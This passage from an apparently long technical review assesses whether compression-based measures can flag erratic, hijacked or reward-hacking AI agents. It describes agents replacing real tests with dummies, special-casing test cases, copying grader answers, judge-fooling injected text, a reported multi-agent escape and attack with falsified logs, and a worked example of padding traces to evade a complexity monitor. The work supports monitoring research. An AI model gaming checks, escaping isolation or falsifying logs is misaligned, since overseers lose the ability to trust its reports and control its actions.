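S is the conversation so far, A is the Llama model's reply and S′ is the other model's next message. H is entropy, and I is the amount by which knowing S and A reduces uncertainty about S′. P is the share of the total information that helps predict the next message from the earlier text. The researchers calculated P from token frequencies, without using the meaning of the text.

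P and a related measure detected the disturbances in nine out of nine trials per condition. P usually fell sharply but sometimes rose. Nine out of nine is compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 66 per cent, and the result comes without a false-alarm rate. The disturbances were also obvious. P compares token frequencies across turns, so the experiment shows that crude statistics can reveal a break in a conversation, but not that counting phrases in a single message would.

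Compression can compare messages too. Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, studied Moltbook, a social network whose members are all AI agents. They wanted to find agents that post much the same comment everywhere. If two texts compress to a and b bytes separately, with a the smaller size, and to j bytes when joined together, their normalised compression distance is

$$\frac{j-a}{b}$$

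Adding a near-copy of a text hardly increases the compressed size, so the distance between the two is close to 0. For unrelated texts it is close to 1. The researchers averaged the distance over 30 random pairs of comments from each agent that had at least ten comments. The average was below 0.5 for 3.6 per cent of agents, which suggests that these agents were filling in a template. It was 0.8 or higher for 67.5 per cent.

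A phrase count on each comment separately would miss these templates, because a well-written comment has a normal count however many times it is repeated. But Shekkizhar and Earle warn that the distance is unreliable for short texts, and the typical comment had only 22 tokens. If two unrelated comments each compress to 80 bytes plus gzip's 18 bytes of overhead, their distance is 80/98, or 0.82, when it should be 1. Agents that write short comments can therefore look more repetitive than they are.

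Comments with a high distance can still be poor. About 65 per cent of comments shared no distinctive vocabulary with the post they answered, and a language model that judged a sample most often labelled them spam or off-topic.

### Ordinary text that would trip the alarm

Normal text has no single level of complexity. Hadad and colleagues found that model-written text compressed more than human text, and that the gap grew after about 20 sentences. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, however, reports that machine text was 8.5 per cent less compressible than human text. Text therefore needs separate baselines, as actions do.

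Harmless repetition is common even in prose. The same paper includes a machine-written children's story that uses the same sentence form for the bunny eating the grass and the fox eating the bunny. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) flags a loop only when a five-word sequence repeats more than five times, because commands to voice assistants contained up to five intentional repeats. Ginart and colleagues expect their penalty to do worse when a user asks for the letter "a" repeated 100 times.

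Suppression can also remove real speech. Zolkepli played Whisper models 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase really was repeated a known number of times. The Malay version that produced the least false text over silence and noise had no output for 58 per cent of the clips.

Lists and tables repeat their layout on every line. A cleaning schedule might read "Room 101: clean", "Room 102: clean" and so on for 30 rooms. Each line after the first adds only about one phrase to the Lempel-Ziv count, and gzip would compress the schedule well past Whisper's threshold. The threshold would therefore flag both a correct schedule and the output of a model stuck on "Room 101: clean".

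Code can cross either threshold. Indentation, repeated keywords and similar function calls make it compressible, but an encryption key or an image stored as text in the code looks like random characters.

A change of language can also push the measure either way. If a user asks for a translation from English into Thai, a program that counts phrases over characters finds nothing to copy when the Thai begins, so its count rises and the translation can look garbled. But gzip works on bytes, and UTF-8 uses three bytes for each Thai character. The first two are nearly always the same, so gzip can shrink ordinary Thai much more than English, which can make the same translation look repetitive.

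An analyst can reduce these false alarms by splitting a reply into code, tables and text in each language, and giving each its own baseline. However, this leaves shorter pieces to measure, and a loop inside a table is still hard to distinguish from the table's normal repetition.

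## Whether erratic agents show it in their actions

An agent's actions form a much shorter record than the text it writes. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, parsed 143,209 runs of coding agents. On a shared set of 110 tasks, twelve combinations of recent models and settings averaged between 13 and 54 tool calls per run. Only one averaged more than 50, roughly the length at which a Lempel-Ziv phrase count becomes useful for finding loops.

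No study discussed here computed Lempel-Ziv complexity on agents' actions and tested whether it picks out erratic runs. The evidence comes from related measures, such as entropy, loop counts and repeated commands. Most of the studies compare successful runs with failed ones, which is only a rough substitute for comparing orderly runs with erratic ones. An agent can fail in an orderly way, for example by misreading the request and carefully fixing the wrong thing.

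### How predictable failed runs are

Cho and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because they estimated the quantity that Lempel-Ziv complexity tracks. For three datasets, they calculated the uncertainty about the next symbol, in bits, for a reader who knows none, one, two or three of the symbols before it:

| Dataset | None known | Last one | Last two | Last three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 2.16 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
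| SWE-smith (coding) | 1.98 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.68 |

Most of the reduction comes from knowing the last symbol. (The small rise for Mind2Web must be an estimation error, because extra knowledge can't increase the true uncertainty.)

Much of this order comes from the log format. Half of the SWE-agent symbols stand for replies from the computer, which normally alternate with the agent's actions. Alternation alone would cut the uncertainty from 2.16 to 1.16 bits, most of the drop to 1.06, because the reader would always know whether an action or a reply came next. The agent's habits appear mainly in the next column, where the reader also knows the previous action and the uncertainty falls to 0.80.

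The measure can still rise somewhat. If a SWE-agent run kept its mix of actions but lost their order, its entropy rate would rise from about 0.79 to 1.16 bits. By the long-run formula, that is an increase from 12 phrases per 100 symbols to 17 or 18.

Failed runs show almost no such increase. Uncertainty about the next symbol, given the previous three, differed by at most 0.07 bits between successful and failed runs. That gap amounts to about one phrase in a run of 100 symbols, or seven in a run of 1,000, which would be hard to detect by counting phrases in a run of ordinary length. The comparison covers only the two coding datasets, because Mind2Web doesn't record success.

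These averages over many runs could hide changes in opposite directions, though. When Cho and colleagues sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into two groups, 44 per cent were stuck, typically in a loop of edits, and lasted 99 steps on average. The other 56 per cent lasted 29 steps on average, and nearly all of them submitted an answer. An alarm works on single runs, so it might catch some of the stuck ones even though the averages barely differ.

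Tests on single runs gave modest results. A simple classifier using only a run's length and the plain entropy of its actions ranked failed runs above successful ones between 55.5 and 77.0 per cent of the time across nine datasets, where chance is 50 per cent. It did worst on ATBench, the only dataset whose labels concern safety. On SWE-agent the figure was 69.0 per cent, but length alone reached 65.9 per cent in a separate test, so entropy seems to have added little.

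Plain entropy ignores order. Recurrence analysis, which looks at how often a sequence returns to earlier symbols and how long it then goes on repeating itself, is a closer relative of Lempel-Ziv complexity. Four recurrence measures ranked failed SWE-agent runs above successful ones about 70 per cent of the time. On WebArena, a set of web tasks, they did so only 34 to 42 per cent of the time, which means that repetition was more common in successful runs. (Cho and colleagues also compressed some of the sequences with gzip, but only to describe the datasets.)

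### Different frameworks and harder tasks

A framework is the software that gives a language model its tools and workflow. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether signs of failure found in one framework hold in others. It analyses 64,380 runs by 126 pairings of a model with a framework, all on the same collection of real software faults.

They labelled each step with its type of action, whether the previous step had produced an error, and whether it fell in the first, middle or last third of the run. From these labels they calculated several measures of order:

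- Transition entropy is the entropy of the three-step patterns in a run.
- The revisit rate is the share of two-step patterns that had already occurred.
- The backtrack rate captures short back-and-forth movements, in which a two-step pattern returns after one other.
- The self-loop rate captures three identical labels in a row.

They also measured how often an agent repeated a command word for word. The table covers the 119 configurations with enough successes and failures to compare. The last column converts the average effect across these configurations into the chance that a failed run scores higher than a successful one.

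| Measure | Lower in successful runs | Higher in successful runs | Failed run scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 111 configurations | 4 | 66% |
| Revisit rate | 113 | 3 | 63% |
| Transition entropy | 106 | 9 | 61% |
| Backtrack rate | 102 | 8 | 58% |
| Self-loop rate | 95 | 18 | 56% |
| Word-for-word repetition | 86 | 15 | 53% |
| Error rate | 47 | 48 | 50% |

The direction of the effect is fairly stable for most measures of order, but its size varies. For transition entropy, over 90 per cent of the variation between configurations was beyond what chance would produce. The framework explained 51 per cent of that excess variation and the model family 18 per cent, although randomly assigned framework labels would typically have explained about 33 per cent. A threshold tuned on one framework may therefore be badly wrong for another.

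The relationship between entropy and success had no consistent direction in the final quarter of runs. Low entropy went with success in 45 configurations and with failure in 46. An agent that narrows its behaviour at that point may be closing in on a solution or repeating steps without progress, and a Lempel-Ziv count over the last window of a trace would not distinguish the two.

Failed runs had both higher entropy and more revisits, which is odd because repetition normally lowers entropy. Run length probably explains much of this. A longer run has time for more kinds of pattern, which raises this type of entropy, and more time to return to old ones. The number of steps was more strongly linked with failure than any other measure in the table.

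The link between longer runs and failure is misleading, because hard tasks both take more steps and cause more failures. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents that had all attempted the same 500 tasks. Every agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by 14 to 112 per cent. But when the paper compared different agents on the same task, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed ones. They were longer on 263 of the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't.

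Comparing different agents on the same task also has a weakness, because better agents may simply work for longer. Hägele and colleagues avoided this by taking repeated runs of one model on one coding task and splitting them at the median number of actions. The longer and shorter halves had similar scores, so length seems to be a poor predictor of success when the agent and task are fixed.

Ma and colleagues compared each configuration's successes with its failures across different tasks, so task difficulty could also explain part of their results for entropy and revisits. Using windows of equal length would not remove this effect, because an agent that is working normally may still search more widely or retry more often on a hard task.

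### Productive and stuck repetition

Loops are the erratic behaviour that Lempel-Ziv complexity can best detect, but much useful work is also repetitive. In Cho and colleagues' data, failed SWE-agent runs returned to earlier actions 54.8 times on average, compared with 25.3 times for successful runs. In WebArena, successful runs returned more often, 9.9 times compared with 6.4 for failed runs. These are raw counts, which tend to be higher in longer runs.

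The same researchers built a monitor that flags a run when it repeats earlier actions too often and tries few different ones. On SWE-agent, it caught 95.5 per cent of failures, and 85.9 per cent of its alarms were correct. However, 84.3 per cent of all runs failed. These figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 84 per cent of the successful runs, and flagging every run would have scored slightly better on the measure they used.

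A stricter threshold on returns alone worked better, catching 38.9 per cent of failures and wrongly flagging about 10 per cent of successful runs. The strictest threshold caught 11.3 per cent of failures with no false alarms. Extreme repetition was therefore a reliable sign of failure in this dataset, but most failures didn't involve it.

George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tried to separate the two kinds of repetition directly. In a productive cycle, an agent calls the same tool again and again but makes progress each time. In a bad cycle, the repeated calls add nothing. The researchers ran a stock-market assistant 1,575 times and labelled 57 runs as containing bad cycles, either because the agent hit a limit on repeated calls or because it kept regenerating information it already had. They then compared four detectors:

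| What the detector looks for | Bad cycles caught, of 57 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent calls between the same two components | 25 | 525 |
| Unusually frequent sequences of calls | 50 | over 100 |
| Very similar outputs | 52 | 267 |
| Frequent sequences, then very similar outputs | 49 | about 30 |

The second detector is the most similar to a Lempel-Ziv count, since both respond to repeated sequences and ignore what the calls returned. It found most of the bad cycles, but at least two-thirds of its alarms were false. Checking only for similar outputs also worked poorly, partly because the program rated the price histories of two different companies as similar. Combining the two methods removed most of the false alarms. The researchers chose each threshold on the same runs they used for scoring, so the results would probably be somewhat worse on new data.

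An analyst can bring some of this information into a phrase count by making results part of the alphabet. Suppose that two agents each go through six rounds of editing (E) and testing. One repairs a fault every round, so the number of failing tests falls from 5 to 0. The other always has 5 failing tests. With tool names alone, both traces are E T E T and so on, with three phrases. If the number of failing tests replaces T, the traces become

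E · 5 · E4 · E3 · E2 · E1 · E0

E · 5 · E5E5E5E5E5

and the counts are seven and three. This is not foolproof, because an agent whose edits break and repair tests at random would also produce a varied string.

Mehtiyev and Assunção used a code of this kind, with 13 symbols that distinguish, for example, a clean edit from one that causes a syntax error. In their example, two agents each spent 32 steps on the same fault in an astronomy library. One explored the code first, failed several times and then got a test to pass. The other edited on its first step and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the run ended. The second agent's run would have a low phrase count, but so would much of the middle of the first agent's run.

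Badertdinov and Golubev use two simpler signs that an agent is stuck. They count how many times in a row it repeats the same failing command on the same files, and they measure the unproductive tail, which is the number of actions after the last passing test or the last successful change to a non-test file. When they raised Claude Opus 4.8 from its lowest to its highest effort setting, its runs grew from 31.3 to 54.4 actions, but the unproductive tail became half an action shorter. Most of the extra actions went into exploring and reading. A Lempel-Ziv phrase count would have changed simply because the runs were longer and had a different mix of actions.

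Some endless loops have nothing to do with the model's choices. The surrounding program may call the model again whenever a result fails a check, with no limit on attempts. A cap on steps or spending stops these loops without statistical analysis.

### Hijacked agents

A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has hidden in something it reads, such as an email or a web page. Its actions may suddenly depart from the user's task, so hijacking is a useful test of whether a change of purpose can be detected in the sequence of actions.

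In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) studied three detectors that ignore the content of messages. They trained the detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of synthetic runs, and then tried them on AgentDojo, which contains recorded runs of real models. The AgentDrift and AgentDojo columns show how often a detector ranked a hijacked run above a normal one.

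| What the detector reads | AgentDrift | Correct alarms if 2% of runs are hijacked | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten summary figures, such as length and variety of tools | 83.0% | 5.4% | 48.2% |
| The same figures and a count of each tool | 87.9% | 7.6% | 47.3% |
| The same figures and the order of the tools | 93.6% | 23.8% | 51.3% |

The order of actions clearly carried information within AgentDrift. But about three in four alarms from the best of these detectors would be false if 2 per cent of runs were hijacked. On AgentDojo, all three detectors were no better than chance. Detectors of the same types reached 74 to 84 per cent when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo runs, so those runs do contain a usable signal, but it differs from the one in AgentDrift.

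The detector based on tool order also did worse with unfamiliar tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names from it, its ranking score fell from 93.6 to 67.4 per cent and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5 to 73.7 per cent. A phrase count doesn't depend on recognising particular tools, but a tool that is new to a trace always ends a phrase, so giving an agent more tools would still shift its baseline.

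The detector that transferred well was a language model that read the user's request together with each action and its arguments. It had no training on either collection and reached 93.0 per cent on AgentDojo. This suggests that the difference between hijacked and normal behaviour lies largely in whether an action serves the request. A single unauthorised payment may add one or two phrases to a trace, about as many as a legitimate payment would. At a 2 per cent attack rate, only 9.6 per cent of the language model's alarms would be correct under its standard decision rule.

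### Unpredictable within a run or across runs

All the measures so far apply to single runs, but an agent whose runs are each orderly can still do something different every time. Suppose that two agents each attempt one task four times, using the actions search (S), read (R), edit (E) and test (T):

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | SRSRSRSRSRSR | SRETTSERRTSE |
| Run 2 | ETETETETETET | SRETTSERRTSE |
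| Run 3 | RERERERERERE | SRETTSERRTSE |
| Run 4 | STSTSTSTSTST | SRETTSERRTSE |
| Phrases in each run | 3 | 8 |
| Phrases in all four runs joined together | 9 | 9 |

Each of agent A's runs is orderly, with only three Lempel-Ziv phrases, but the runs have little in common. Agent B's runs look irregular, but after seeing one, an observer can predict the rest. An alarm that checks each run separately would rate B as more unpredictable. Joining each agent's runs into one sequence isn't enough to tell the agents apart, because both sequences have nine phrases.

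Comparing the joined count with the sum of the separate counts shows the difference. For agent B the sum is 32, and joining the runs saves 23 phrases, or 72 per cent, because phrases in each run can be copied from the one before. For agent A the sum is 12, and joining saves 3 phrases, or 25 per cent. This comparison requires several runs of the same task, and with real agents it would need a baseline, like any other measure.

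Arigbabu proposes a more direct measure, trajectory entropy, which is the entropy calculated with each complete sequence of actions as one outcome. It is 2 bits for agent A, the maximum for four runs, and 0 for agent B. It was also 0 for Arigbabu's study-plan agent, which took its five steps in the same order every time.

Trajectory entropy works only for short or rigid routines, because two long runs that differ in a single step count as entirely different outcomes. In the coding data of Cho and colleagues, 82 per cent of runs followed a unique path. Those runs covered many tasks, but repeated runs of one long task would also rarely match exactly, so the measure would be near its maximum whether or not the agent was erratic.

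Variation between runs isn't necessarily a fault. An agent may reach the same good result by several routes, which is why Arigbabu suggests comparing the variety of paths with the variety of outcomes. The error-incoherence of Hägele and colleagues, the share of a model's error due to variation between runs, concerns outcomes alone. For coding tasks, they recorded which unit tests each run's code passed. If a share $p_i$ of the runs pass test i, the error-incoherence for one task works out as

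$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i (1-p_i)}$$

Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error. On a task with two tests, an agent that always passes the first and always fails the second has an error-incoherence of 0. An agent that passes only the first test in half of its runs and only the second in the other half has an error-incoherence of 0.5. Both agents pass half the tests, but only the second agent fails different tests in different runs.

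With a single test, the formula reduces to the pass rate, so an agent that succeeds in nine runs out of ten scores 0.9. A very reliable agent whose few errors don't repeat can therefore score high. The formula doesn't include the agent's actions, so an agent that took a very different route each time but always failed the same tests would score 0.

Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter runs of the same coding task and found higher error-incoherence in the longer ones, so the rise with length is not just a side effect of hard tasks needing more steps. Their measure can't show whether the actions in those longer runs were also less orderly.

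Measuring variation across runs takes many attempts at each task, but most users ask an agent to do a job only once. A company could instead give its agents a fixed set of test tasks at regular intervals. Badertdinov and Golubev show that averages over such sets can be quite stable. They repeatedly split each agent's runs of the same tasks in half and compared the halves on six measures of behaviour, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests. The halves differed clearly on at least one measure in 30.5 per cent of the comparisons, but on three or more in only 0.8 per cent. When two different models ran in the same framework and had almost equal success rates, they differed on three or more measures 96.7 per cent of the time.

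In another test, they summarised each agent's behaviour in eight figures, including an entropy, and tried to recognise the same agent from its work on different code repositories. The closest match among 111 agents was correct for 85.1 per cent of queries. This success may partly reflect differences in the tasks each agent received. Still, it suggests that comparing averages over many runs could reveal a change in an agent, for instance after a model update, even when no single run looks unusual.

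## Whether gamed behaviour leaves a mark

An agent that games a test may work in an orderly way, so we have less reason to expect its phrase count to change than we do for an erratic agent. In the coding data of Cho and colleagues, even successful and failed runs had nearly equal entropy rates. A screen could catch gaming only if gaming changed the count in a predictable direction.

### Three patterns of gaming

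Suppose a coding agent can search (S), read (R), edit (E), test (T) or run some other command (X), and an honest stretch of 12 steps splits into six phrases, S·R·RE·T·ETR·ETET. The table compares this stretch with three ways of gaming. In the top row, each symbol stands for a whole answer instead of an action.

| Behaviour | Trace | Phrases | Honest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the same answer to 12 questions | A·AAAAAAAAAAA | 2 | 12, if all answers differ |
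| Hunts for a flaw in the grader | S·R·X·SE·XR·T·XE·RS | 8 | 6 |
| Then exploits the flaw repeatedly | E·T·ETETETETET | 3 | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut in one of its edits | S·R·RE·T·ETR·ETET | 6 | 6 |

The stock answer lowers the phrase count, and the shortcut leaves it unchanged. The hunt raises the count and then lowers it. The two windows average 5.5 phrases, so an average over the whole run would hide both changes. These traces are invented and far too short for a real measurement, but each pattern has documented cases.

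### Stock answers

AlpacaEval 2.0 ranks chatbots automatically. It gives each chatbot 805 instructions, and a language model judges each answer against one from a reference model. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered a program that ignored the instructions and always returned the same text.

Flattering text, such as a claim to meet every criterion, won less than 1 per cent of comparisons. A text that imitated the judge's own format won 76.8 per cent after an adjustment for length. It contained an instruction to ignore the answers above, followed by a fake instruction with two empty answers, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. Adding an opening string found by random search raised the win rate to 86.5 per cent. The best verified real model had 57.5 per cent.

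If each answer is treated as one symbol, Lempel-Ziv parsing splits the 805 identical answers into two phrases, while 805 different answers would give 805 phrases. This signal is very clear, but a simpler check for duplicate answers would also catch the repetition. The signal is also easy to remove. Zheng and colleagues showed that the cheating text also works when it follows a normal answer, which makes every answer different.

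Measuring each answer separately may not detect gaming. The same researchers tested a filter based on perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability and is therefore closely related to the entropy rate. They used a small model, GPT-2, to score stretches of 32 tokens, and set the threshold at the highest score among the reference model's own answers. The hand-written cheating text scored below the threshold, so the filter did not catch it.

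Judges remained vulnerable to stock answers the following year. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that an answer of only punctuation, such as a colon, could get a false pass from GPT-4o up to 35 per cent of the time. Judges the researchers trained to resist such answers were almost never fooled. Tests of agents have similar weaknesses. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a Berkeley team built an agent that scored 100 per cent on six benchmarks without solving a single task.

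### Hunts and shortcuts

Trace length is not an obstacle in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The paper gave agents 20 large software tasks, such as rewriting a whole system in another programming language, with a median of 2,347 steps, and audited 1,300 runs for attempts to cheat.

One agent had to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for managing large groups of computers. After about 25 steps, it concluded that doing the task honestly was infeasible and looked for a way around the grader, which required at least 3,000 passing tests. It changed a script that runs when the grader builds the program, so that the script would empty the real tests and add 3,005 dummy ones. The dummy tests would be extremely repetitive, but a program generates them, so they never appear as separate actions in the trace. The agent's own actions were some exploration and a few edits.

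Exploration followed by a bypass seems to be common. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, deleted actions one at a time from cheating runs to see which most affected their detector. About 54 per cent of the total effect came from the first fifth of a run, where agents typically inspected the grader before exploiting it. But honest agents also tend to explore at the start. An agent that investigates an unfamiliar fault and then settles into editing and testing could easily produce the same rise and fall in phrase count as the hunt in the table.

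Other shortcuts come late and take up little of the trace. Desai and colleagues describe an agent that did substantial honest work on an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. At step 1,505, it decided to replace the part that should reject invalid programs with code that recognised the test cases and rejected exactly those. The trace would show this as an ordinary edit. A normal run of that length would have about 200 phrases in Deng's four-letter code, and the edit might add one or two.

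A shortcut can also replace most of the work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes a task in which an agent has to extract certain identifiers from a large log file. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model found a file in which the grader stored the answers and copied them in two calls. A two-step trace always has exactly two Lempel-Ziv phrases, so the phrase count gives no information beyond the trace's length.

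Length may be a useful sign of gaming. In the audit by Desai and colleagues, attempted exploits used 5 to 45 per cent as many tokens as honest runs on the same task. But length can vary just as much between normal runs. The same model used up to 12 times as many tokens in one framework as in another.

### What does detect reward hacking

None of these studies computed a phrase count, but they tested other detectors, and a new screen should be compared with those. The most useful comparison is Belenky and colleagues' detector, because it is also meant to be inexpensive to run and they tested it with and without the agent's written reasoning.

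The data came from Terminal-Wrench, a collection of agents' runs on command-line tasks. Cleaning left 7,114 runs, of which 2,386 were hacks. The encoder is a small neural network that reads the task description, the agent's reasoning, its commands and their output, and turns the whole run into 128 numbers. It learns to give similar numbers to runs with similar labels. The labels record whether the run earned a reward, whether it was a hack, and whether the agent had been told to hack. A simple classifier then turns the 128 numbers into a probability of hacking. No task appeared in both the training and the test data.

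They report the AUC, short for "area under the curve", which is the probability that a randomly chosen hack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen run without one. Suppose three hacks score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two other runs score 0.5 and 0.1. The hack has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (The rankings reported earlier for failed and hijacked runs are the same measure, written as percentages.)

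| Detector | AUC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, with reasoning | 0.947 | 83% |
| Same encoder, reasoning removed | 0.621 | 9% |
| New encoder, trained without reasoning | 0.763 | 23% |
| Language-model judges, with reasoning | 0.947 | 62% |
| Language-model judges, reasoning removed | 0.917 | 44% |

The top row corresponds to about 185 of 223 hacks caught in the test data, with about 23 false alarms among 467 other runs. An alarm multiplies the odds that a run is a hack by about 17, compared with less than 5 for the encoder trained without reasoning. The judges had a somewhat easier task because their comparison runs did not include agents that were told to hack but didn't.

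The encoder without reasoning still had much more information than a phrase count would, since its input included every full command and the output. The hacks it caught often contained commands that searched for files with "check" or "verify" in their names. The hacks it missed were mostly listing, reading and searching files, which looked just like legitimate work. In a trace of action types, both groups would appear as S and R.

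The judges' results in the bottom row show that actions contain strong evidence of hacking, but finding it requires understanding the commands, and a phrase count discards their meaning.

Adding a phrase count to a better detector might still be worthwhile if it caught hacks the detector missed. In a test on 500 runs, the full encoder caught 143 of 167 hacks. An encoder that was not given the reasoning caught only seven that the full encoder missed, all borderline, and added 43 false alarms. A phrase count uses even less of the record, so it would probably add less.

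The encoder's results may somewhat overstate how well it detects hacking. The hacks came from agents told to hack, and a language model then rewrote their messages to remove references to those instructions. The other runs apparently kept their original wording, so the encoder may have learned to recognise the rewriter's style as well as the hacking. The encoder is also easy to fool. When another model rewrote the reasoning of 30 detected hacks in neutral language, the encoder missed seven. In a short artificial sequence, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of hacking from 0.003 to 0.877.

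Even so, the encoder is cheap enough to weaken the main argument for phrase counting, which is its low cost. The encoder takes about a tenth of a second per run on a laptop, and the researchers estimate that it costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge. Unlike a phrase count, it needs labelled examples of hacking.

### Rules, audits and internal signals

Thaman used fixed rules instead of a trained model to flag hacks. Thaman's benchmark gives 13 models realistic tasks that contain possible shortcuts, and logs every command and every file read or changed. Reading the grader's private folder, for example, counts as a leak. Manual review confirmed 47 of 50 flagged runs and found no hacks in 50 unflagged ones. With a sample that small, up to about 7 per cent of all unflagged runs could still contain hacks, which would be as many hacks as the rules found in total.

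The most common exploit in this benchmark was skipping required steps. One agent had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it, but instead made up plausible results and handed in an empty model file. Skipping steps changes the sequence of actions and might lower a phrase count, but a rule that checks whether the agent ever trained a model would be far more reliable. A phrase count would also have little data, because successful honest runs took a median of 12 tool calls on standard tasks and 23 on hard ones.

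Closing the loopholes probably reduced exploits more than any statistical alarm would have. When Thaman restricted file access and made the grading stricter, the share of runs with exploits fell from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent, with almost no change in the success rate.

In the audit by Desai and colleagues, a language model read each run and the submitted work, then scored the run for suspicion from 0 to 1. The audit found an attempt to cheat in 13.8 per cent of the 1,300 runs, and a deliberate bypass in the final submission in 10.2 per cent (132 runs). None of the 132 earned a reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. The researchers treat these rates as lower bounds, since the audit can't find cheating that leaves no evidence.

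An alarm for unusually low Lempel-Ziv complexity would probably find more stuck agents than dishonest ones. In their logs, some agents made the same call many times in a row, up to 877 times. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, succeeded in 41.9 per cent of the runs with the least of this repetition and 3.2 per cent of those with the most. In a subset of 526 failed runs, 165 ran out of time and 81 involved cheating.

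The written reasoning is useful because agents often explain in it what they are doing. Where the reasoning was visible, 72 per cent of the exploits Thaman found came with an explicit justification, usually that the shortcut was efficient. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, likewise found that agents often submitted exploits they recognised as invalid. But the other 28 per cent of Thaman's cases had no such justification, and an agent's explanation may be misleading. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) therefore instructs its judge to assess what a response does and to distrust the agent's account. It also gives the judge a description of the task environment, without which the judge could not tell a solution from an exploit.

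A company with access to a model's internals can also look for reward hacking there. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a model's internal signals while the model writes. On three models trained with varying amounts of reward-hacking data, the monitor's F1 scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o's judgement of the answers, so any mistakes GPT-4o made affect them too.

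### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was serious misconduct, but it wasn't random or confused. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

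Many of these agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, and they tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. One agent divided the work into projects and sent out hundreds of assignments, which other agents often split up further. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that this coordinator had taken over from the message board's creator, another agent whose computing budget was running out.

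Nobody has reported a complexity score for these runs, so we can only infer what it would have been. Agents that had been working alone began to read messages, reply and carry out assignments. If the coding scheme had a symbol for such exchanges, the agents' traces would have contained new patterns. The phrase count might then have risen when the agents joined and fallen again as they settled into assigned work. A comparison between agents could also have shown that hundreds of supposedly independent traces had begun to share patterns.

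The Lempel-Ziv score could not have shown that the target was a real company, because scanning a practice computer and scanning somebody else's can involve the same types of action in the same order. A baseline from earlier cybersecurity tests would also include plenty of legitimate searching and failed attacks. A much simpler alarm for any communication between agents that should be isolated could have gone off at the first message.

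The agents worked out how to make the logs show a different command from the one that ran, and METR found such falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The passages were small, so they would have changed most phrase counts only slightly. But any monitor that relies on the logs, including a language-model judge, would have treated the false commands as real.

A complexity score takes little compute and might have helped a little after the incident. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to analyse them. Sorting the transcripts by sudden changes in complexity could have suggested where to start reading, but sorting them by the number of messages sent would have been simpler and more clearly related to the incident.

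### Changing the score on purpose

An agent can change its phrase count without changing what it achieves. Take the repeated exploit from the table, which has three phrases in 12 steps. Replacing two of those steps with one harmless search and one harmless read gives

E·T·S·ETE·TR·ETET

which has six phrases, the same as the honest stretch. The hunt needs the opposite treatment. If the agent spreads its 12 steps over two windows and fills each window with six repeated steps, the windows become

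S·R·X·SE·XR·RRRRR

R·T·X·E·RS·SSSSSS

and both have six phrases. The disguise costs 12 extra steps, none of which looks suspicious by itself. A check for long runs of the same action would notice this version, but the agent could pad its trace in a less obvious way.

An agent doesn't have to know about the measure for this to happen. The mice that earned rewards for complex choices produced more complex sequences, although they don't seem to have learned the rule. Saanum and colleagues did the reverse with simulated robots. Their training method reduces the reward for each action by an amount that depends on how much longer the action makes the compressed record. In simplified notation, the robot maximises

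$$\tilde r_t = r_t - \alpha\left(\log \pi_t + \ell_t\right)$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $\pi_t$ is the probability with which the robot chose the action, and $\ell_t$ is the extra length that the compressor LZ4 needs to store the action after the recent ones. The constant α, set to 0.1 for most tasks, controls how much the two terms in brackets matter. The $\log \pi_t$ term, which is standard in this type of training, encourages varied choices, while $\ell_t$ encourages repetitive sequences.

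As a simulated walker learned under this method, its movements became more compressible and its rewards rose. In most of the eight tasks, robots trained this way learned faster than those trained with the standard method and often finished with higher rewards. A second version of the method rewarded actions that a neural network could predict from earlier ones. Robots trained with this version held some joints still and switched others between two extreme positions.

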